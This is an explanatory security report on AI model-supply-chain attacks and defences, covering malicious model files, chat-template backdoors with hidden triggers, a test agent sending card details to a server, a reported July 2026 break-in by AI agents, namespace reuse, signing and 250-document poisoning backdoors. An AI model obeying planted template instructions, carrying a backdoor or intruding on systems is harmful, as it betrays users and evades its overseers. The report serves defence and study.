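Both fake models were designed to send stolen data to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face through the site's normal upload service. In April, JFrog's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) described a similar method, in which an npm package stored stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. A company that uses Hugging Face every day is unlikely to notice one more connection to it. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download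 from the site but blocking them from uploading.

### Dynamic analysis of model loading

Dynamic analysis can detect hostile code that a file scanner does not recognise. An analyst can load the model in a sandbox and record its system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, connect to a network or start another program. A normal load reads the model file and some library files and reserves memory. If the model is already on disk, the loading program should not need to contact a server, open a command shell or read the user's login keys.

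ModelTracer, the dynamic tool that missed nearly half of the malicious pickles in Kellas and colleagues' test, looked for a short list of suspicious calls and commands. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) instead presents RE-MOAT, a tool that has a list of actions a normal model performs and reports everything else.

The researchers made a separate list for each combination of library and phase of use. For PyTorch and Keras they covered loading a model and running it on an input, and for TensorFlow only running it. They built the lists in three steps:

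1. They ran 600 harmless models that they had generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and recorded the system calls.
2. They translated the calls into actions. For example, the same call can reserve memory or open a file, depending on its settings.
3. An analyst checked each new action to make sure that a hostile model could not misuse it. This took between 10 minutes and 3 hours per action.

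The finished lists have between 4 and 21 entries each. Models built with the same library interact with the operating system in much the same way, even if one classifies images and another writes text. When RE-MOAT tests a model, it starts the library before it begins recording, so that the library's start-up activity doesn't cause false alarms. Recording added at most about three seconds in the team's measurements.

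RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in the first test. Many exploited published flaws in Keras, but the tool had no rules for specific flaws. One group of attacks used a weakness that was not yet public, which the researchers had noticed while studying harmless models.

RE-MOAT then flagged 23 of 77,974 model files loaded from Hugging Face, and a manual check confirmed that all 23 were malicious. That is about one in 3,400, closer to MalHug's rate than to the much higher rates for "unsafe" models. With no false alarms on nearly 78,000 files, the false-positive rate for similar files is probably below 0.004%, or fewer than 80 false alarms in a scan of two million models.

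The test cannot show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed, because nobody checked the ones it passed. The team also excluded about 12% of the collected files because they needed extra software to run. These files may behave less predictably than the rest, so their false-positive rate could be higher.

RE-MOAT's miss rate on PickleBall's collection of malicious files depends on what counts as malicious. With the earlier labels, after a few corrections, it missed 21 of 80 files, or 26%. Digregorio and colleagues relabelled all 21 as harmless, which reduced the tool's error rate to zero. Their reasons are mostly convincing. Eighteen only printed a message, and another crashed before it could do anything. But one of the 21 tried to run a script that was missing from the collection, and it might have been dangerous with the script present.

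### What a sandbox test misses

Dynamic analysis detects only what happens during the recording. RE-MOAT's large test covered only loading, so hostile code that waited for the first prompt, or for a certain date, would have gone undetected. The tool can also record a model as it answers a prompt, but the researchers did not evaluate training.

Malware can also check whether it is in a sandbox and do nothing malicious if it is. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, and Digregorio and colleagues explain that they knew of no real model files that did it. But attackers on model hubs already have the technique. The fake Privacy Filter's password stealer checked for virtual machines and debugging tools, and for disks, screens and memory too small for a normal computer.

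In that case the checks came too late to hide the attack from a sandbox, because loader.py had contacted an outside site and started PowerShell before the stealer ran. A sandbox that ran the script would have recorded both. RE-MOAT would not have run the script, because it loads model files with the library's own functions and ignores separate scripts. A sandbox test for this threat would need to follow the instructions on the model's page, as a victim would.

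### Model code that steals training data

Li and colleagues designed an attack that would be hard to detect with any of these methods. The victim is a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on private data, perhaps on a computer with no internet connection. The Python code shipped with the model searches the training data for secrets such as passwords and API keys, and makes the model memorise them. When the company offers the model to the public, the attacker retrieves the secrets by prompting it.

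The code does all this with the same kinds of arithmetic as every language model. It opens no network connection and reads no unusual files, so a record of system calls would look normal. The extra training also does not appear in the loss that engineers monitor during fine-tuning.

The researchers tested the attack on a small Llama model, which they fine-tuned separately to write code, answer medical questions and summarise emails. They planted artificial secrets in the training data at about the density of sensitive text in a collection of real emails. The attack recovered more than 98% of the secrets exactly in all three tasks, and the models' scores on their ordinary tasks fell by less than 3%. At nearly twice that density, recovery dropped to 67% for the small model and 85% for a larger one.

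Four static tools, including Bandit and ModelScan, raised no alerts on the malicious code. Such tools search mainly for risky functions and known patterns, which the attack does not need. Li and colleagues then asked two AI models to review the code, Gemini 3 Pro 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times. All 30 reviews missed the attack and described the code as unusual engineering. Because the test covered only one program and two models, it does not show how well AI review works in general. The researchers accept that a person who traced the data through the code by hand might find the theft.

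The attack made fine-tuning take about 14% longer, and it might make the changes to each layer's weights look abnormal. But a company would notice either sign only if it knew what to expect from a clean version of the same model. Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of each example and adds random noise, reduced recovery to zero in the tests. It can also remove more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and hostile model code could switch it off. Deleting passwords and keys from the data before training is more reliable, because model code can't memorise secrets that aren't in the data.

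## The GGUF trojans of November 2026, and inspecting chat templates

On 26 November 2026 the security project malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 2,428 downloads of them by the next day. The number of victims is probably much smaller, because one person can download a file several times and loading these files did not run malicious code. Harm could occur only if a user pasted a command into PowerShell, or if an AI agent with permission to run commands followed a hidden instruction.

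All five were "uncensored" models, which people download because they refuse fewer requests. Two came from an account called Mir2k. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected soon. The other two repositories later held working models with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. Their chat templates were clean until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that added a hidden message in French, instructing the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell. Running that line would extract the program from the model file and start it.

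The program, ollie, gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It steals browser passwords, targets cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and takes pictures with the webcam. It also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. Mir2k's models made up 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads, but anyone who downloaded one before 26 November received the program without the template that would help start it.

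The other three models came from an account called timdedid and contained no hidden program. They were identical copies of a small Qwen model. Whenever the user's message included the words "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script from a website and run it. Malspark could not recover the script, so the attack's purpose is unknown.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, puts the downloads by then at 2,807. Hugging Face does not seem to have commented publicly on the case. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 29 November that a timdedid model was still available from Ollama's library, with 173 downloads. KIberblick identified it without downloading it, by matching the hash in Ollama's listing to that of the malicious file.

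### The layout of a GGUF file

A GGUF file starts with a short header that identifies the format and gives the number of tensors (the tables of numbers that make up the weights). The metadata comes next, and it describes the model's design and tokenizer and includes the chat template as plain text. The rest of the file is a list of the tensors with their sizes and positions, a little padding, and then the weights.

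Programs such as llama.cpp, a widely used engine for running GGUF models, read only the parts of the file that the header and list point to, so they ignore anything after the last tensor. Mir2k could add an 11-megabyte program there without changing how the model loaded or answered. Adding a program this way would not work in safetensors, because its loader rejects files with extra bytes. But safetensors models also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, and an attacker can alter those in the same way as in GGUF models.

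Mir2k also tried to hide the program from scanners. In one model, Mir2k added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, Mir2k compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that identify a Windows executable. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus tools and pickle scanners raised no alert on either file.

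### How a template adds a hidden instruction

A chat template marks who wrote each message, but it can also contain conditions. Suppose a cookery website adds a harmless rule to its template that puts the sentence "Give all quantities in grams" before the conversation if the user's latest message contains the word "recipe". A user who asks for a pancake recipe gets an answer in grams and never sees the added sentence. A question about opening hours gets the usual answer, because the model receives exactly the same text as it would without the rule.

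An attacker can use the same kind of rule with a different sentence. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define the attack formally. Let m be the conversation and T(m) the text that the clean template produces from it. The attacker chooses a trigger phrase τ and an instruction π. The altered template T′ then works as follows:

- If the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) is π followed by T(m).
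- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The second rule makes the backdoor hard to find by testing. Without the trigger, both templates give the model the same input, so testers cannot tell from its answers which template is in use.

The added instruction goes into the system message, where a model's operator normally sets its rules, and appears ahead of the operator's own instructions. Models are trained to give the system message priority. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that may have hundreds.

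A different template flaw, from 2024, let a malicious template run commands on the user's computer. The Python package llama-cpp-python ran each template without a sandbox, so the template could reach Python's own functions. Version 0.2.72 of the package fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, by restricting what a template can do. The fake Llama model of 24 November 2026 had a template of this older kind.

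Sandboxing does not stop the newer attack. It keeps a template away from the computer's files and commands, but it must still let the template write text for the model, which is the template's purpose. The models from Mir2k and timdedid used only ordinary template features and did not rely on a software flaw.

### Accuracy with and without the trigger

Fogel and colleagues tested how reliably such a backdoor works in 18 open-weight models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights each. Fogel and Cohen work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems and had publicised the attack in July 2025.

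Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with a clean or a backdoored template, and with or without the phrase "please answer precisely" in the prompt. If the prompt contained the phrase, the backdoored template added an instruction to give plausible but incorrect answers. On average, the models answered 90% of the questions correctly with the clean template and no phrase, and 15% with the backdoored template and the phrase. Neither the phrase nor the backdoor alone changed average accuracy by more than 1.7 percentage points.

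The wrong answers were easy to believe. When the trigger was present, a model asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become confidently answered a doctor, though the correct answer was a priest.

Larger models were often more vulnerable. The trigger cut the accuracy of a 70-billion-weight Llama model from 97% to 0.2%, and that of a 1-billion-weight version from 72% to 19%. One small Qwen model still answered 68% of questions correctly with the trigger present. Better models are probably more vulnerable because they follow instructions more closely, including malicious ones, but the study did not test this directly.

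In a second experiment, the template instructed the model to include an attacker's web address in its answer. The models did so in about 90% of triggered cases when told to show the address and in 81% when told to hide it in a comment, but never without the trigger. The attack also worked in four engines for running models, as one would expect, since each engine applies the template before the model reads anything.

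The researchers then tried the attack on AI agents, where the consequences can be more serious. They asked a web-browsing agent to buy two items from a mock shop. Once the checkout form appeared, the template added an instruction to send the card details to the researchers' server. The agent sent the details in all four trials, then completed the purchase as normal. In three trials without a checkout, it sent nothing.

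Seven trials is a small sample, but the team also ran 3,868 tasks on two standard agent benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which tests whether agents follow planted instructions, the attack succeeded in 61% and 69% of triggered cases for two of the models. For the third, Qwen3-8B, it succeeded in only 19%, partly because the model often reached its output limit before it finished reasoning. Without the trigger, the attack succeeded in at most 0.8% of cases.

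Existing defences helped little. Most look for hostile instructions in emails, web pages and other outside text, but this instruction comes from the template. On the second benchmark, one defence reduced the attack's success rate against a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed all its ordinary tasks.

Fogel and colleagues also uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and report that its scanners flagged none of them. Their published evidence is a screenshot of one completed scan, but the lack of alerts on the November models supports the finding.

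Pillar Security (2025) had warned that a repository's page could display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that this was a display issue, not a security flaw. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for deciding which models to trust. Hugging Face does scan for malicious pickles, even though they, like malicious templates, use their format as its designers intended.

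### A behavioural threat in a readable file

These models do not fit the division into code-execution and behavioural threats. The timdedid files contained no hostile program, and the harm would have started with the model's response to a message. Under that division, the attack would count as behavioural and be paired with a behavioural test.

Such a test might have worked in this case, because "What is" is so common that a tester would probably have used it by chance. To see the full effect, though, the tester would also have had to give the model a tool for running commands. A tester would probably have missed a rarer trigger, but someone who reads the template can see both the condition and the instruction without guessing the trigger.

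The Mir2k models combine the two classes. They contained hostile code, but loading the model did not run it; the model's answer had to persuade a person to run it. The template was clean until 26 November, so even a thorough behavioural test before then would have found nothing. After that date, a single prompt would have revealed the PowerShell line.

Fogel and colleagues overstate their case when they claim that static code analysis cannot detect template backdoors, since one of the defences they propose is itself a form of static analysis. But the analysis is difficult for the reason they give, which is that the harm depends on what the added text means. The cookery website's rule about grams and an attacker's rule about passwords can have the same structure and differ only in the meaning of the sentence they add.

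### Four ways to inspect a GGUF file

The simplest check is to extract the template and compare it with the one the model's original developer published. Fogel and colleagues released a small program that does this by comparing the hashes of the two templates and, if they differ, showing the changed lines. An added condition would stand out even if the attacker had disguised part of it.

A strict comparison would also flag the many templates that people change for good reasons. A company may add its own instructions or safety rules, and someone who converts a model may simplify the template to suit a particular program, as the uploader of Apertus to Ollama did. Fogel and colleagues therefore consider the method impractical for a whole hub, though they did not measure how many false alarms it would raise. A company that uses its own template can avoid most false alarms by comparing files with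 the version it has approved. A user could also compare each new download with the previous one, and pinning a version would prevent an unnoticed swap like the one on 26 November.

Another approach is to compare the templates' output. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* page describes a tool that runs a file's template on a fixed set of conversations and checks whether the text differs from what the source model's template produces. This should ignore changes that affect only the template's layout. But if none of the test conversations contains the trigger, a backdoored template will produce the same text as a clean one and pass.

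A scanner can instead search the template for suspicious structure, which doesn't require a trusted original for comparison. Fogel and colleagues suggest looking for three features together: a loop over the messages, a condition that tests the user's words, and an added system instruction that depends on that condition. Each is common in legitimate templates. The combination is more suspicious if the added text also contains a web address, a claim of special authority or an instruction to keep something secret.

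This method would probably have found the timdedid models. It might have missed Mir2k's, because their templates added the instruction to every conversation without a condition. An attacker who expects such a scan can also encode the trigger or spread the condition over several parts of the template. Rules loose enough to catch these variants would flag more legitimate templates, including the one with the rule about grams.

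The last check looks for bytes after the final tensor. The header and the list of tensors determine where the weights should end, so the scanner only has to compare that position with the size of the file:

extra bytes = file size − (start of the weights + end of the last tensor, measured from that start)

This calculation works whatever the extra bytes contain, so neither filler nor compression would have hidden ollie. It would also have exposed both Mir2k models from the day they were uploaded, while their templates were still clean. False alarms should be rarer than with the other methods, because there is little reason for a legitimate model to contain megabytes of unused data. Some files might end with harmless padding or leftovers from a conversion program, so a scanner should also check how much extra data there is and what it looks like.

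However, the check would not have found the timdedid models, which had nothing after the weights. It would also miss a program hidden inside the weights, a technique that Düzgün traces to a 2021 study called EvilModel. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, examines both the template and the end of the file without running the model. It can also write a clean copy with the same weights.

### What the large surveys found

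Three large-scale surveys have examined public GGUF models. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes one by the data-analysis company Splunk. *Canary* presents the results of another free scanner, which searches templates for suspicious structure.

| Survey | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | About 157,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 | No malicious templates |
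| *Canary* | 185,000 models with more than 130,000 templates | 24 dangerous templates, 20 able to run code in vulnerable software and 4 that altered behaviour |
| Düzgün | 572,184 templates from all public repositories in November 2026 | 5 malicious models |

Hodgkinson's result is reassuring but not conclusive. His team removed duplicates and irrelevant differences, leaving about 50 templates to inspect. In the same month, Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reported around 2,600 distinct templates on Hugging Face. A malicious template might appear in only one or two repositories, so the value of Hodgkinson's survey depends on whether his team's filtering would have kept such a rare case. His team also downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, so it could not have seen a program at the end.

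The survey provides some evidence about false alarms. Hodgkinson compared the templates shown on repository pages with those inside the files and found that the differences were generally harmless, such as changes of style or adaptations to different software. A scanner that flagged every mismatch would therefore have raised many false alarms.

Canary's makers claim no false positives, but this depends on what they count as a false positive. All 24 templates may contain a dangerous feature without being part of an attack. In the clearest example of altered behaviour, the template adds a link and an instruction not to mention the hidden instructions. The model's name begins with "test", so somebody may have uploaded it as an experiment. The makers describe the tool's findings as reasons for a review, not proof of malice.

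Malspark did not count these 24 templates among its five malicious models. Their owners may have deleted them before November, or malspark may have treated them as demonstrations. As with malicious pickles, the totals depend on whether a survey counts attacks or the means to carry them out.

### Why most alerts would be false

Malicious models are so rare that even an accurate scanner would mostly flag harmless ones. Malspark's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, a figure given by Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. Suppose that the five malicious ones were the only ones, and that a scanner catches all five but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

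1. The number of harmless repositories is 226,310 − 5 = 226,305.
2. The scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or about 226.
3. It raises about 231 alerts in total, of which 5 are real.
4. The share of real alerts is 5 / 231, or about 2%.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, or one false alarm per 45,000 harmless repositories. None of the template surveys has shown that a scanner can reach that rate and still catch every attack.

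A false-positive rate of 0.1% could still be good enough for a hub. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alert, all 231 would take about 39 hours. The work could take less time because many models share a template, and once a reviewer has approved a template, the hub can accept exact copies without another review. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files.

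The same scanner would be less useful if it displayed a warning to every user. About 98% of the flagged repositories would be harmless, and few users could tell which ones by reading a template. Many would learn to ignore the warnings, as they may already ignore those for pickle files.

Users can avoid the problem by supplying a separate, reviewed template instead of using the one inside the file, which ThreatRoundup recommends and llama.cpp allows. The template should use the same markers the model saw in training, or the model may perform badly. An AI agent with permission to run commands should also work on a machine that holds no real accounts or passwords, in case a malicious instruction still reaches it.

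In the longer term, developers could sign their templates so that software can recognise approved ones automatically. Speakers at a 2026 conference of OWASP, a software-security foundation, proposed adding signable templates to CycloneDX, a standard for listing software components. A signature would show which publisher approved a template, but users would still have to decide whether to trust that publisher.

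## Reused account names, and checking where a model came from

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by a two-part name, the account followed by the model, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. When an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. The new owner can then upload a model under the old model's name, and every program that still uses the two-part name will receive the replacement. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) demonstrated this attack for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Checking the publisher's name would have exposed the fake Privacy Filter, but it cannot detect this attack because the name is correct.

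Users may not notice that the original has gone. If the owner deletes the account, programs that need the model get an error until the attacker uploads a replacement. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, perhaps after a company merger, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one. The redirect stops working once somebody registers the old account name and uploads a model with the same name. Programs that use the old name never get an error, so their developers have no reason to investigate.

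Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud platforms that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Both listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts, and Vertex AI still showed Google's green tick beside those models. For each platform, they registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell, which the platform ran. On Vertex AI they reached an isolated container with limited access, and on Azure they obtained the permissions of the endpoint that served the model.

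They also found thousands of projects on GitHub that used names an attacker could register, including some well-known projects. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, offered several models under such names too, so a user could receive a malicious replacement without visiting Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano give no exact count of the projects. They also describe no real attack, so their findings don't show how often attackers have exploited these names.

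Google learned of the problem in February 2025. It now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the researchers also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but neither account of the work describes a fix by those companies. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk still existed. Google's scan may also miss a model if an attacker registers the owner's name within hours of its deletion, because the account will exist again by the next scan and the model may look normal unless Google also checks the account's age.

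A file scanner might have found the reverse shells in these demonstrations, but it would not find a replacement model whose weights the new owner had trained to misbehave. To detect replacements of any kind, the user has to check that the files are the ones the original publisher released.

### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

The publisher makes a hash by running a file through a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The user hashes the downloaded file and compares the two numbers. If even one bit of the file has changed, the numbers will almost certainly differ, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. However, the user must get the expected hash from a trustworthy source, because the new owner of an abandoned account can publish malicious files with correct hashes, which will pass the comparison.

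Pinning sets which version of a model a program downloads. Hugging Face keeps each model's earlier versions and gives each version an identifier calculated from its contents. A program that specifies only "Author/ModelName" gets the latest version. If the developer puts a version's identifier in the "revision" setting, the program can download only that version. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* explains that this holds even if someone else takes over the name. The new owner's repository would not contain the old version, so the download should fail. The setting also accepts a label such as "main", but a label gives no protection because the owner can attach it to new files.

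A pinned program won't receive the publisher's corrections, and it stops working if the publisher deletes the model. For important systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the model and then keeping a copy in the company's own storage. Pinning also can't show whether the first version was genuine, so a developer who pins a fake will keep getting it.

A digital signature ties a list of hashes to an identity. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and only that key can produce signatures that are valid under the matching public key. A user who knows the publisher's public key can therefore check every new release without finding a trustworthy hash for each file.

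### The OpenSSF specification

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain what it covers, and the signing tool's page on PyPI explains the verification. Together they describe five steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model, including the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
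2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the result in a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. The user's program checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to the expected signer.
5. It hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Signing the files as a set helps because many attacks change only a small file beside the weights, such as a configuration or template. IBM signs its Granite models and tells users to make sure nobody has added, removed or modified any file before they run the check.

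Publishers can sign models with their own keys or certificates, or use Sigstore, a free signing service. With Sigstore, the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no long-term key to steal. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where publishers can look for any they did not make.

The user has to know who should have signed the model. In the example commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the user enters the expected identity and the service that vouches for it. Anyone with an account can sign a model, so a valid signature would mean little without this check. An attacker who took over an abandoned name could sign the malicious replacement with a valid signature. The check would fail only because the attacker's identity did not match the one the user had entered.

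NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* says the company signs every model in NGC, its model catalogue. IBM still calls its signatures experimental. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, signs the models it has tested for its customers. Kaggle has a prototype that signs models automatically as people upload them. These signers are large companies, and a volunteer's fine-tuned or converted model is much less likely to have a signature.

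### One model and two copies

Suppose a publisher releases a model as four files: the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template. The publisher signs all four. A volunteer converts the model into a single quantized GGUF file, and an attacker copies the original and changes one line of the template. Both keep the publisher's signature file beside their version. Verification against the publisher's signature gives these results:

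| Version | Signature on the manifest | File hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's release | Valid | All four match | Pass |
| Volunteer's conversion | Valid | The four listed files are missing, and the GGUF file is not on the list | Fail |
| Attacker's copy | Valid | Three match, but the template does not | Fail |

Verification detects the attacker's copy however small the change is, and nobody has to understand the template. The attacker could sign the altered copy, but the signature would not come from the expected publisher. Deleting the signature would make the copy look like any other unsigned model. Verification therefore protects users only if they require the expected publisher's signature.

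The volunteer's conversion fails verification even though the volunteer did nothing wrong. A hash depends on the exact bytes of a file, and quantization changes nearly all of them. Quantization also discards information. If the conversion rounds both 0.1234 and 0.1241 to 0.12, nobody can tell from the result which number the publisher's file contained, so the publisher's hashes can't be recovered from the GGUF file. Verification would also fail if the volunteer had planted a hostile line in the template, so it can't distinguish an honest conversion from a malicious one.

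The volunteer could sign the GGUF file, but a valid signature would show only that the volunteer had released it. Users would still have to trust the volunteer's account of where the file came from. Commercial copies have the same limitation. NVIDIA's instructions use the example of a Llama model that Meta made and NVIDIA signed. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but users rely on NVIDIA for the connection to Meta's release.

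Users can still check part of the conversion by comparing the template with the signed original. If the conversion program gives identical output each time, they could also check the weights by downloading the original, repeating the conversion with the same program and settings, and comparing the hashes. A user who does this no longer needs the volunteer's copy, but one person could do it on behalf of many others.

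A signed record of the conversion would be more practical. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim ties a model to a hash, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim gives some other fact about the model, such as a test score. An honest converter would need to make a provenance claim that the file with this hash came from running this program, with these settings, on the files with those hashes. A user could then compare the input hashes with the publisher's signed manifest. In a longer chain, such as the one behind the Apertus copy on Ollama, each party would have to add its own record.

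Even a complete chain depends on its members' honesty, because the volunteer could sign a description of an ordinary conversion and upload something else. The simplest solution is for publishers to produce and sign the popular converted formats themselves. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) describes a search filter, added in May 2026, that makes originals easier to find by hiding fine-tuned and quantized versions. But the filter doesn't prove that a conversion came from the model it names.

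### A gate for incoming models

Developers can easily forget to check signatures by hand. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes automating this check. A company would put a gate between outside sources and its own systems, and the gate would check every model before it could enter for training or use.

The gate looks for two sets of signed claims, each tied to the model's hash. Training claims cover how the model was made, including the datasets, code, settings and hardware. Release claims cover what the user is getting, such as the file format, whether the model includes custom code, the results of security scans and the permissions it needs. The gate verifies the signatures, rejects unsafe formats and runs its own static scan. It can also use results from a sandbox if the company has one. It then allows the model, blocks it or quarantines it for a person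 to review, and records the reasons.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code during loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. The team could convert the model to a safer format or obtain a signed record of its origin. If a sandbox test then showed the model starting programs or contacting an outside server, the gate could block it.

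The proposal is a four-page position paper without measurements. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that how well a gate would work depends heavily on how many publishers sign their claims. At present, a strict gate would send most models from a public hub to quarantine, and reviewers might start approving them without much thought. The planned evaluation would count an attack step as covered if at least one of the gate's rules responded to it. A gate that quarantined every model would get a perfect score, so the number of harmless models held back would be just as important, and Tan and colleagues plan to measure that too.

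A draft from SLSA, a framework for securing the software supply chain, defines a record of where a company obtained a component, whether its hash and signature were correct, and whether the company's admission rules allowed it. This record would help the company find every system that used a model later shown to be malicious.

A valid signature shows who released a model, but the model may still be unsafe. The makers of a malicious model can sign their own files, and every check will pass for anyone who accepts their identity. An honest publisher can also sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and verifying it before each use, but notes that the guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training systems. Similarly, a signature on a scan or test score shows who reported the result, but the result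 may be wrong. Tan and colleagues accept that integrity checks cannot rule out a backdoor. Customers of a hosted model cannot run even a basic integrity check, because they have no file to hash.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

A hash or signature from the same site as the model may be worthless if an intruder controls the site. In July 2026 an intruder, a system of AI agents, got into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the company's data processing and run code on one of its machines. It then stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI later found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack.

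Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or applications. It described its software packages and container images (ready-made software environments) more firmly, as "verified clean". The company didn't explain in its disclosure how it checked the models, or whether the intruder could have changed them. The disclosure came only days after the discovery, while outside specialists were still investigating. The documented facts give no reason to think anyone altered a model, but they don't show that the millions of models on the site were independently checked.

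The incident shows why users should not rely on the hub alone. An intruder who could change stored models might also be able to change the hashes displayed beside them. Pinning would help only if the user's software recalculated the hashes, because otherwise the hub controls which files it sends for a given version. A publisher's signature gives better protection if the private key is kept off the hub and users get the public key from somewhere else. NVIDIA's instructions don't meet the second condition, because users download the model, the signature and the certificate for checking it from the same service. Someone who controlled that service could replace all three, though a user who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice.

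Automatic signing by the hub has a similar weakness. In the prototype that OpenSSF describes, the hub signs each model under the uploader's account identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. This is convenient and could bring signatures to many more models. But an intruder with enough control of the hub might be able to sign altered files, although the public log could later reveal it. If the hub identified signers only by account name, someone who took over a deleted account's name could also produce signatures that looked like the previous owner's. Identifying signers by a permanent account number that the hub never reissued would prevent this.

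Thieves can also steal a publisher's access token, which lets a program upload files to the publisher's account. After the break-in, Hugging Face advised its users to replace their tokens. A month earlier, it had begun letting publishers upload from automated build systems without storing a token, which leaves fewer tokens to steal. But a user who downloads a model still can't tell whether the upload was genuine unless the publisher has signed the files with a key the thief doesn't have.

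## The 250-document experiment, and poisoning that ordinary tests miss

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned training documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is a huge amount of text. The team behind the paper included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

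The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger, the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, which came to 260 billion tokens for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

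To measure success, they gave each model 300 excerpts of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. If pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the text before it, then for n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Text with a perplexity of 50 is, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

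With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed on all of them. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their number mattered much more than their share of the data. Anthropic's charts show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model but by between 400 and 520 in the others. With 500 documents, the increase was almost the same at every size.

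The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate.

The main experiment has clear limits. Gibberish is easy to measure but of little use to an attacker who wants to steal data or plant security flaws. Anthropic notes that earlier research found it harder to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. The largest model tested was small by current standards. The researchers tested the models right after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive the later stages.

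### How a backdoor forms

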